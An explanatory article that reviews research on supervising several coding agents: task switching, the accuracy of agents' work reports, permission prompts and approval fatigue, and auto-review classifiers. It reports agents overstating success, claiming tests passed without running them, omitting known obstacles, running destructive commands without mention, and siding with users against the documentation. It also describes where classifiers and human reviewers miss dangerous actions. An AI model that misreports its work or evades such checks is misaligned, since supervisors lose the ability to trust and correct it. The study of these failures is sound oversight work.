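In one failed run, an agent had to change how the Click library handles default values. It added the later requirement correctly but didn't apply the same rule to an earlier case, and failed four of the seven tests for the new behaviour. In another, an agent returned to the right code and made the intended repair, but when it was time to submit, it looked through the changes in all five copies and never produced a usable patch for the main task.

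Chang and colleagues then built an add-on for OpenCode that selects the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task. It also keeps a short summary of each task's goal, constraints, progress and remaining work. With both features, DeepSeek's success on interleaved tasks rose by 15.5 points to 47.0%, and GLM's by 5.5 points to 48.5%, which nearly closed the gap for both. Selecting the relevant parts of the conversation accounted for most of the gain (11.0 points for DeepSeek and 3.5 for GLM).

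The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Each agent tried each task only once per version, so GLM's gain is 11 tasks out of 200. The researchers also chose the tasks partly by how agents had done on them before, so the loss on ordinary work could differ.

A developer who gives every task its own session already keeps the conversations apart. The more relevant result for her is the gain from adding summaries after the history had been selected, which was 4.5 points for DeepSeek and 2.0 for GLM. She should also avoid putting an unrelated request into a session just because its window is open.

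### When the supervisor comes back

Switch-SWE tests how well an agent recovers after switching tasks. With parallel sessions, each agent can stay on one task while the developer switches between them, and there is much less evidence on how well developers recover. Long and colleagues' interviewees had trouble getting back into a task after an interruption. In their short experiment, participants rated getting back into a task as easier with ParallelPilot.

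Chang and colleagues cite studies from 2006 to 2011 on how programmers resume interrupted work. These studies predate coding agents, so they don't cover a supervisor returning to code that an agent wrote. KC and Budathoki's takeover experiment could be repeated with people by giving developers an agent's half-finished task, with and without a handoff record, and measuring how long they take and what they get wrong.

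Until somebody does that, it seems sensible to put the undecided question first in a record meant for a person, in case an agent is waiting for the answer. An agent will normally read the whole record, but a developer coming back to three tasks may read only the top of each.

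## Can a supervisor rely on an agent's account of its work?

A work report is an agent's account, written for a reader, of what it did and achieved. Handoff records, "reported done" labels on task boards, and the messages that end most sessions, which list the agent's changes and whether it succeeded, are all work reports. They all depend on the agent describing its own work accurately. A developer with three sessions may read little else before deciding whether to merge. The execution record, a log of the agent's commands, edits and outputs, is more reliable but usually too long to read.

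Most individual claims in agents' work reports are accurate. But in one random sample, more than a third of the reports contained at least one claim that was wrong or went beyond the evidence. Reports also leave out a lot that a supervisor might need. She can rely on them to decide where to look, and to accept work that would do little harm if it were wrong. For anything else, she needs the evidence behind the claims.

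### False claims, unsupported claims and omissions

Suppose the agent on the retry ticket finishes with the words "All import tests pass."

An agent's claim that all tests pass is false if the log shows a failing test. The claim is unsupported if the agent ran only the new retry tests, or ran all the tests and then edited the code again. It may be true, but the execution record doesn't show that it is. If every test passes because the agent deleted the one that kept failing, the claim is true, but leaving out the deletion is a serious omission.

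The developer can catch a false claim by comparing it with the log. An unsupported claim takes more work because somebody has to run the missing check. Omissions are the hardest to catch because there is nothing in the report for her to check. She would find out about the deleted test only if she read the diff or happened to ask about it.

### How often claims go wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a claim unfaithful if the execution record contradicts it or doesn't support it. The team, from Peking University and Microsoft, randomly picked 500 sessions from the SWE-chat logs of real users, dropped those without a suitable work report, and took one report from each of the remaining 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool log up to that point, and another verified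 the labels. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't run a test for it.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The accuracy figures they give for their detector imply that a smaller share of individual claims was unfaithful, about one in five (484 of 2,356). The average report made nearly six claims.

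At that rate, a developer who receives three reports has about a 75% chance (1 − 0.6276³) that at least one contains an unfaithful claim, assuming errors are independent across reports. That is much higher than her chance of receiving broken code, because some unfaithful claims are harmless. One agent reported that a project's pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14 when it had added only 4. When the user questioned the count, the agent corrected it to 10.

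The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their session logs, which date from January to April 2026. Reports from newer agents, or from agents working on private company code, could be better or worse.

### What agents overstate

To see what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 claims:

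| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the page still asked for 100 results. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a code checker had run. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without any test that singled it out. |
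| Evidence from the wrong source, place or version | 8.3% | An agent said its fix was on a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They include only errors that users noticed, so the share for overstated success is probably too high. Users discover that a feature doesn't work when they try it, while a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for months.

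In one case, a user wanted changes merged into an existing pull request. The agent merged them, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried a different branch name, which changed nothing, before it found the mistake and pushed the merge to the fork.

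Another agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". But the deployment system's healthy result was for an older commit. The server was still running the old code, and the new build hadn't started.

Neither agent made up its evidence. The first developer could have asked for proof, received 225 genuine test results, and still been wrong about the pull request. She needed to know which commit the pull request pointed to, and the second developer needed to know which commit the server was running.

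Dealing with an admitted error took the user an average of 4.29 more turns, with a median of three. The agent spent a median of 5.57 minutes responding and running commands, but a few very long cases raised the average to 12.71 minutes. These times exclude the time the user spent reading or thinking. Some of the effort went into finishing or repairing the work, which would have been necessary even if the agent's report had been accurate. But for someone with several sessions, each extra turn also means returning to a task she had stopped thinking about.

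Users sounded dissatisfied in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of a random sample from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at the broken software itself.

### An automatic check on reports

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector from the patterns in the admitted errors. It uses a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to check a work report against its execution record. It looks for mistakes in the description of the work, whereas a reviewer agent inspects the code. The model picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the record, looking for the kinds of error in the table above. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with a quotation from the report, the evidence and a reason. The model's input includes nothing from after the report, so it can't base its label on a user's later complaint.

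The researchers compared the method with the same model given the same material and a single plain request to find unfaithful claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that were flagged. The counts in the last two rows were calculated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
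| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, or about one for every six or seven reports. In one report that it caught and the plain request missed, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a particular file because the agent hadn't checked, although the command normally creates that file.

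These scores cover only claims that could be checked against the record. The researchers also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. A developer could still use the detector to decide which claims to check first. It wouldn't have caught the deleted test, because it checks the claims in the report, and "All import tests pass" was true.

### What reports leave out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader can learn about the work from reports alone. Their study, CtxGap, used 37 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. In each one, the agent investigated the bug, wrote a fix, tested it and reported the result, and then assessed the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model drew facts from the full record and turned them into questions, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did.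 The same model then tried to answer the questions from different material:

| What the reader had | Score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The readers here were language models. A person would probably learn less from the terminal output than they did, because it was about four times as long as the reports and few people would read it all.

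Reports were incomplete even when the work had succeeded. For 30 tasks in which the fix passed hidden tests, readers at the last stage scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, although the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risks. When Xu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write, answer and grade a new set of questions about the same sessions, the gap between reports and full record was 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7.

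A good report could score badly on questions about details a supervisor doesn't need, such as script names. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models judge which of 200 questions were about things that could affect a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 scored questions that both models judged relevant, readers answered 55.3% correctly using reports and 91.4% using the full record. So the gap isn't limited to trivial details, although no person judged which questions were relevant.

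In one case, an agent working on Django found that its change could cause a server error for some projects with custom user accounts. The error would appear when somebody changed their password and then used the site from another device, where Django should have logged them out. The agent's reports didn't explain when this would happen, so a developer who read only those reports would have had no reason to test for it.

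### Why a mention is not enough

Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that the report had mentioned the event but given too little detail in 55% to 59% of cases, and had not mentioned it in 34% to 42%. Adding another brief mention of the event didn't raise the readers' scores. Adding evidence from the record raised them by 18.9 percentage points compared with the mention alone, but the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, which made a gain likely.

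For example, the import agent might write, "Hit a timeout on large imports and worked around it." The developer can't tell from this whether she should worry. The agent could more usefully write, "Importing 50,000 records in one transaction timed out, so I save them in batches of 1,000. If a later batch fails, the earlier ones stay in the database." Now she can see that the workaround breaks her rule that a failed import must save nothing.

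The developer could also ask the agent about its work. When Xu and colleagues put the questions to a copy of the agent's session, it answered 93.6% correctly. But she has to know what to ask, and if she has never heard of the timeout, she won't ask how the agent got around it.

The kind of question a supervisor asks also matters. Asking "Is it finished?" tends to produce another claim of success. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a developer asked an agent to go through a task again item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer then got an error when trying to add an IP address, because the database lacked the column for it. A supervisor can instead ask, "Which commands did you run after your last edit, and what did they print?" and compare the answer with the log.

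### Does it matter that reports skip most actions?

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) matched the claims in agents' final messages with the logged actions in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. On average, the final messages referred to 9.4% of the actions, which were single steps such as reading a file, making an edit or running a command.

The low count is less alarming than it sounds, because it could hardly be much higher. Each claim could match only one action, and the median session had 59 actions while the median report had four claims. Four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. By this method, "I updated all 12 forms" counts as reporting one edit and omitting the other 11. Supervisors also wouldn't want a report that listed every file the agent opened.

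If leaving out actions were harmful in itself, reports should be less complete in sessions that went badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code than in other sessions. This is a weak test, because people change code for many reasons and unnoticed faults don't count. Still, it gives little reason to care about the 9.4% figure. A supervisor doesn't need a list of 20 file searches, but she does need to know about a deleted test. CtxGap comes closer to measuring such important omissions because it covers the content of the work.

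The same study found that when an agent had followed its stated plan, its report tended to match the order of work in the log. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The comparison is coarse, since it uses only six broad types of action and very short reports. But it suggests that a developer who approved a plan should be careful when the final report reads just like it. The diff and the log are better places to check whether the agent followed the plan.

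Some of the reports also contained claims with no matching action. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when its only commands involving tests were text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but its log contained no command that would create one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count such claims automatically, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge those that simple rules couldn't match. Haiku found support in the log for 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person who read the same logs found support for 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the overall automatic result, that 35.3% of claims lacked support. That figure is close to Yang and colleagues' 37.24% only by coincidence, because theirs is a share of reports rather than claims. Haiku's disagreement with the person is also a reason not to assume that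 every model can do FaithDetector's job.

### Are agents' reports getting better?

Across 20,574 sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found 16,118 problems that came to light because a developer objected, and 22.58% of them involved an agent inaccurately reporting its own work. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell, so misreporting may have become less frequent. As a hypothetical example, if problems fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while the share involving misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, misreporting would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand.

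Part of the rise may come from a shift towards agents that run in a terminal. Misreporting made up 26.66% of problems with these agents and 20.36% of problems with agents in a code editor. The terminal sessions came mostly from later months. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, the rise wasn't statistically significant in either. The data are consistent with agents' coding improving faster than their reporting, but they don't show that reports got worse.

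A new model can still be less forthcoming than the one it replaces. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file, out of their reports. OpenAI's announcement of the models says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A developer who uses the same model through another tool may not get that benefit, and should test a new model's reports on a few familiar tasks before relying on them.

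### Why most agents passed a simpler test

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found much less misreporting of the kind where an agent takes a shortcut and reports the job as done. He gave coding agents small repositories, each with a one-line instruction, a proper way to do the job, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. He tested 14 combinations of model and tool, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Most never misreported in this way in any of their 12 runs. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

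Parikh also counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did.

The agents differed far more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, Codex went along with the user and didn't mention the contradiction. Claude Code never did this. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in another tool, OpenCode. So the tool a model runs in can affect what the user is told, as OpenAI's experience with Codex also suggests.

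Twelve runs are too few to rule out an occasional problem. If the runs were independent, an agent with no failures in 12 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 22%. But even with more runs, this result wouldn't conflict with the others, because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
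| Yang and colleagues | Admitted errors that overstated success | 69.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Score on questions about the work, using only the reports | 52.0% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Logged actions that the report refers to | 9.4% |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Problems raised by developers that involved misreporting | 22.58% |
| Parikh | Shortcuts reported as finished work | None in 12 runs for most agents |

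None of these figures gives the chance that an agent's "done" is wrong. Yang and colleagues count any report with at least one false claim, such as a wrong total or a fix that never reached the server. Parikh counts only cases in which an agent skipped the real work and presented the result as complete. He would not have counted the agent that reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository, because it had done the work. His tasks were also small and self-contained, which left agents fewer chances to confuse two branches or two versions of a server.

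The evidence suggests that agents seldom fake their work but often claim somewhat more than they have established. A supervisor should therefore spend less time looking for invented work and more time checking whether the agent's evidence supports its whole claim. This evidence is narrower than five studies would suggest, because three of them use SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues also started their collection of admitted errors from problems that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* had already identified.

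### Tying each claim to its evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should identify the version of the code it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. With invented details, a report on the finished retry ticket could look like this:

```text
Ticket:       Retry failed imports
Code:         Commit 7d20a. After the push, GitHub shows the same
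              commit as the latest one on the pull request.

Claim:        If every retry fails, the import saves nothing.
Evidence:     test_all_retries_fail passed on 7d20a, with 200 records.

Claim:        All import tests pass.
Evidence:     pytest tests/test_import.py on 7d20a: 13 passed, 0 failed.

Tests edited: One added. None changed or removed.
Obstacles:    The 50,000-record sample isn't in this worktree.
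              Used 200 made-up records instead.
Not checked:  Speed on large imports. Whether the billing script
              can still read the log.
```

The "Code" line would have exposed the push to the wrong repository, because the pull request would have shown a different commit. A deployment report likewise needs to compare the commit the agent pushed with the one the server is running. As with a handoff record, having a program fill in the commits and test results is safer, because an agent can copy an old result by mistake.

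Genuine evidence may not support an agent's claim. The agent that reported "All clean" had only a line stating that a tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. A reader who saw that line beside the claim could have noticed that the line didn't rule out errors. After a 19-millisecond test with a simulated client, another agent promised that a plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. An accurate report would have given the test result and said that startup in the real program was unchecked.

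Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", to the action that verified them. An edit to `importer.py` shows that the agent tried to fix the import, but only a test run after the edit can show that the fix works. Software could flag any outcome claim without such a test in the log.

Nobody has tested whether reports like this lead developers to make better decisions, but CtxGap gives some indirect support for the idea. Adding an ordinary summary to the agent's existing reports raised the readers' score only from 51.2% to 51.8%, while adding a structured summary about twice as long raised it to 59.7%. In a separate comparison, rewriting the reports without making them longer raised scores by about eight percentage points, though the model that rewrote them had the full record to work from. Reports can therefore be improved, but supervisors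 may have to read more.

A supervisor doesn't have to check every line of an agent's account. She should check the evidence for claims that affect what she merges or deploys, but a wrong count of to-do items can wait. She should also avoid rewarding caution for its own sake. An agent that withdraws every claim makes no false ones, but it leaves her to work out what it achieved.

The "Tests edited" and "Obstacles" lines are there so that an agent doesn't simply leave this information out. It can still write "none" when that isn't true, but she can check that false claim against the diff or the log, and a program like FaithDetector has a chance of catching it.

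## When should an agent stop and ask?

Even an honest work report comes too late if the agent has already deleted a production table, so the agent has to ask before taking some actions. But each time it stops to ask, it takes the developer's attention and sits idle until she answers.

An agent may stop to get permission for a specific action, such as running a command, or to find out what the developer wants. Rules in the surrounding software trigger most permission requests, while the model decides when to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

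### Who decides what

| Arrangement | When the agent stops | What it decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before most edits, commands and network requests | What to propose |
| Allow listed actions | Before anything not on the list | When and how to use the listed actions |
| Approve the plan | Once, before it edits anything | How to carry out the plan |
| Ask at milestones | At agreed points, such as a finished design | Everything between those points |
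| Let a classifier decide | When the classifier keeps blocking it | Most of the work, including most design choices |

The *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes settings for most of these. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions, and the developer can add allow rules for commands she trusts, such as `npm test`. In plan mode, the agent can explore the code but normally can't edit it until she approves a written plan. If she wants the agent to stop at milestones, she can write the stopping points into the task.

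In auto mode, a classifier (a second model) checks in her place whether an action may run. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan.

### How a request reaches the developer

Suppose the agent on the retry ticket wants to run a script that resets a test database. In Claude Code, the request goes through these steps:

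1. Claude Code compares the command with the developer's rules. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule normally lets it run, and an ask rule sends it to her.
2. If no rule matches, the mode decides. Manual mode sends the command to her. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit its working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
3. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking her.
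4. Her answer goes back to the agent, which continues or tries something else.

When a session stops to ask something, only that session waits. The others keep running, and any of them may ask something while the developer is reading the first request. If she is working in another Claude Code session, a counter at the bottom of the screen shows how many background sessions are waiting. According to Anthropic's *agent view* documentation, she can answer an ordinary question from the list of sessions, but she has to open the session to answer a permission prompt. If she types "yes" in the side panel instead, the message joins a queue and the agent keeps waiting.

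Codex runs an agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Commands run freely within those limits, but the agent needs approval to go beyond them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says a separate agent can give that approval instead of the developer. If the reviewing agent refuses, the working agent may continue only by a safer method and must not pursue the same result through a workaround.

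### Forty requests an hour

Four agents that each ask ten times an hour produce 40 requests, or one every 90 seconds on average. If each takes 30 seconds to read and answer, the developer spends 20 minutes of every hour on them, not counting the time lost switching between tasks. If she checks only every ten minutes, an agent that asks after six minutes of work waits four minutes for its answer, so it is idle 40% of the time.

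A reviewing agent can remove most of these interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody in manual mode, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that auto-review cuts stops by a factor of roughly 200 overall, though this depends on how a team sets up its sandbox. At that rate, the developer's 40 requests an hour would become one every five hours.

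Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the task explicitly relies on them. The agent on the retry ticket is therefore more likely to decide for itself what happens after the last retry fails. A developer who wants to make that decision should say so in the task.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. At the time of that article, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time.

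Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. To find out whether people are paying attention, somebody has to give them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Only six testers refused a command that auto mode's classifier had allowed, so counting their refusals too would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

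Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database is at risk. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

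In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Doing this can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions. But it was more common among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%), so warnings alone may not help much.

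*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of 107 practitioners admitted they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Writing rules beforehand may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who wrote their own policies stopped fewer unwanted actions than those who approved each action or had a model review the actions. They had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions later.

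*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking more often can be less safe. It compares a guard that asks five times with one that asks 300 times. After 300 requests, the reviewer may approve a malicious action out of habit. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea, though even its least tired testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

Some developers approve fewer actions individually and instead watch the agent as it works. In Anthropic's usage data, people new to Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Watching may work well with one agent, but a developer with four can't watch them all closely.

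### What the classifiers miss

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. A fast filter checks each action, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags. In an early test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

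Usually it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force push, which can overwrite the branch's history. OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial cases of this general kind. Both classifiers are far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

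### Hedwig

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a 48-person study in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the task over a single confirmation at the end.

They built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions when to ask her. She can set firm limits, such as never writing to `config/prod/`, which the program enforces whatever the model decides. Softer preferences, such as reusing existing code, go into the model's prompt when they are relevant. For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score between 0 and 1 by logistic regression:

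score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

The 13 x values describe the action. They include the size of the diff, how much of the code the action affects, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The w values are weights, and b is a constant. After each of the developer's decisions, Hedwig adjusts the weights so that similar actions score higher if she approved and lower if she refused.

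In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig listed them for later inspection. It stopped to ask about those below 0.20. Five approvals on a minor file might reduce questions about that file, while three refusals on a file that other programs depend on would increase questions about it. The developer can withdraw trust from one part of the project without resetting the rest.

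The evaluation had no human participants. Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on the decisions of two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and compared it with Claude Code following written instructions. Each system made 11 changes, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged which ones called for a check-in:

| | Cautious developer (4 needed) | Permissive developer (0 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked 4 times |
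| Claude Code | Asked 2 times, both needed | Never asked |

With one run per condition, this shows that the learning mechanism can change how often Hedwig asks, but not that it helps real developers.

Salerno and colleagues raise another problem with learning from approvals, which is that people may approve because they are tired or in a hurry. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins if she approves at least 90% of the time. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a similar threshold would classify the average user as wanting fewer questions. Hedwig also considers how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help, but nobody has tested whether it can tell trust from fatigue.

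### A rule for when to ask

Asking is worth the interruption if it prevents more loss than it costs:

p × q × L > A

Here p is the chance that the agent is about to do the wrong thing, q is the chance that the developer would catch it if asked, L is the time lost if she doesn't, and A is the time the interruption costs. An ambiguous task raises p. L is larger when an action is hard to reverse or reaches beyond the agent's own copy of the code. With invented numbers, and an interruption that costs three minutes:

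| Action | p | q | L (min) | Expected saving (min) | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in a worktree | 10% | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| Migrate a shared database | 5% | 50% | 480 | 12 | Yes |
| Deploy to production | 5% | 50% | 240 | 6 | Yes |
| Settle an unclear product decision | 50% | 90% | 60 | 27 | Yes |

If the developer is so tired that she catches only 5% of bad commands, the expected saving from asking her about the migration falls from 12 minutes to 1.2. Asking is then no longer worth the interruption, although the migration is just as dangerous. She needs fewer requests, or a safeguard that doesn't depend on her attention. Expected savings are also a poor guide when a company couldn't recover from the loss, such as a leak of all its customer data. It is better to make actions that could cause such a loss impossible.

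An agent should go ahead when the action is easy to undo and affects only the agent's own work. It should ask when the action is hard to undo or affects other people, or when the request has several reasonable meanings that would lead to different work. Developers' preferences are similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous.

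A rule that agents ask before taking irreversible actions should lead to few permission requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, four agents each taking 100 actions an hour would make a total of about three such requests an hour.

A file edit in a worktree rarely needs approval, because the developer can read the diff later and restore any committed version with Git. The agent should commit any uncommitted work before editing, since Git can't recover that work if the agent overwrites it. An edit to a deployment script is riskier than it looks, because the script may later run on a live server.

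An agent with its own test database can run a migration, which changes the database's structure, without asking. If other sessions share the database, the agent should ask, because their tests may start failing. On a production database, adding an empty column is usually easy to reverse, but deleting one destroys data unless there is a backup. The developer should approve the exact migration and know how long a restore would take.

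The agent can deploy to a private test server without asking. A production deployment reaches every user, and although a team can often restore the old code quickly, it can't take back emails or payments that a faulty version sent. The developer should approve each production deployment once, at the end, while looking at the commit and test results. Auto mode blocks production deployments and migrations by default.

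Suppose an agent has to choose between two ways of handling an import whose last retry fails. This is a product decision. The code for either option is easy to change, and a classifier that detects dangerous commands shouldn't block it. But the tests on the next ticket will depend on the choice, so the agent should ask before that work starts. It can write the retry loop while it waits, since both options need one.

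A permission request should describe the effect of the action as well as the command. With invented details, the request to reset the database could look like this:

```text
Run:      python3 reset_db.py
Effect:   Deletes all 12 tables in the shared test database
Undo:     Restore last night's backup, about 20 minutes
Affects:  Two other sessions that use this database
```

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible, and Wu and colleagues recommend previewing what it will change. No one has yet tested whether such previews lead to better decisions.

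### When the agent misjudges the risk

An agent can follow this rule and still do damage if it is wrong about its situation. It may mistake a shared database for its own test copy, or fail to notice that a request has two meanings. In either case it sees no reason to ask. A classifier can make similar mistakes, such as wrongly concluding that the user has agreed.

Hard permissions can limit damage because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. If its database account can't delete tables, the agent can't delete one in production, even if it mistakes production for a test copy. Deny rules in Claude Code apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. An instruction such as "don't push" is weaker because the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, and compaction may remove it.

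Deny rules also have gaps because they match a command as written, so a rule against `git push` may not stop a Python script that pushes. Withholding the password or restricting the account on the server is more reliable. But if restrictions are too tight, the agent asks constantly and the developer may turn the restrictions off. OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox slightly for common safe work, or allowing a narrow command such as `cargo test`, rather than allowing every command that starts with `python`.

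Hard permissions can't stop an agent from building the wrong thing inside its own worktree. Wu and colleagues found that developers intervened more often because an agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). They suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting. A short plan that states the agent's assumptions is a good way to do this, since the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more critically than permission prompts.

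## How far can reward models and other agents do the checking?

A developer with several agents can't read every change closely, and many teams already give part of the job to other models. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five code reviews on the site involves an agent. It also cites a finding from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, that 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review as teams went from low to high AI use.

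A reward model scores a piece of work, while a reviewer agent inspects it and reports faults. Either can show a supervisor where to look first, but each misses too many faults to be the only check before a merge, except where a fault would do little harm.

### How a reward model learns

Reward models for chat assistants usually learn from comparisons. Somebody looks at two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

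loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

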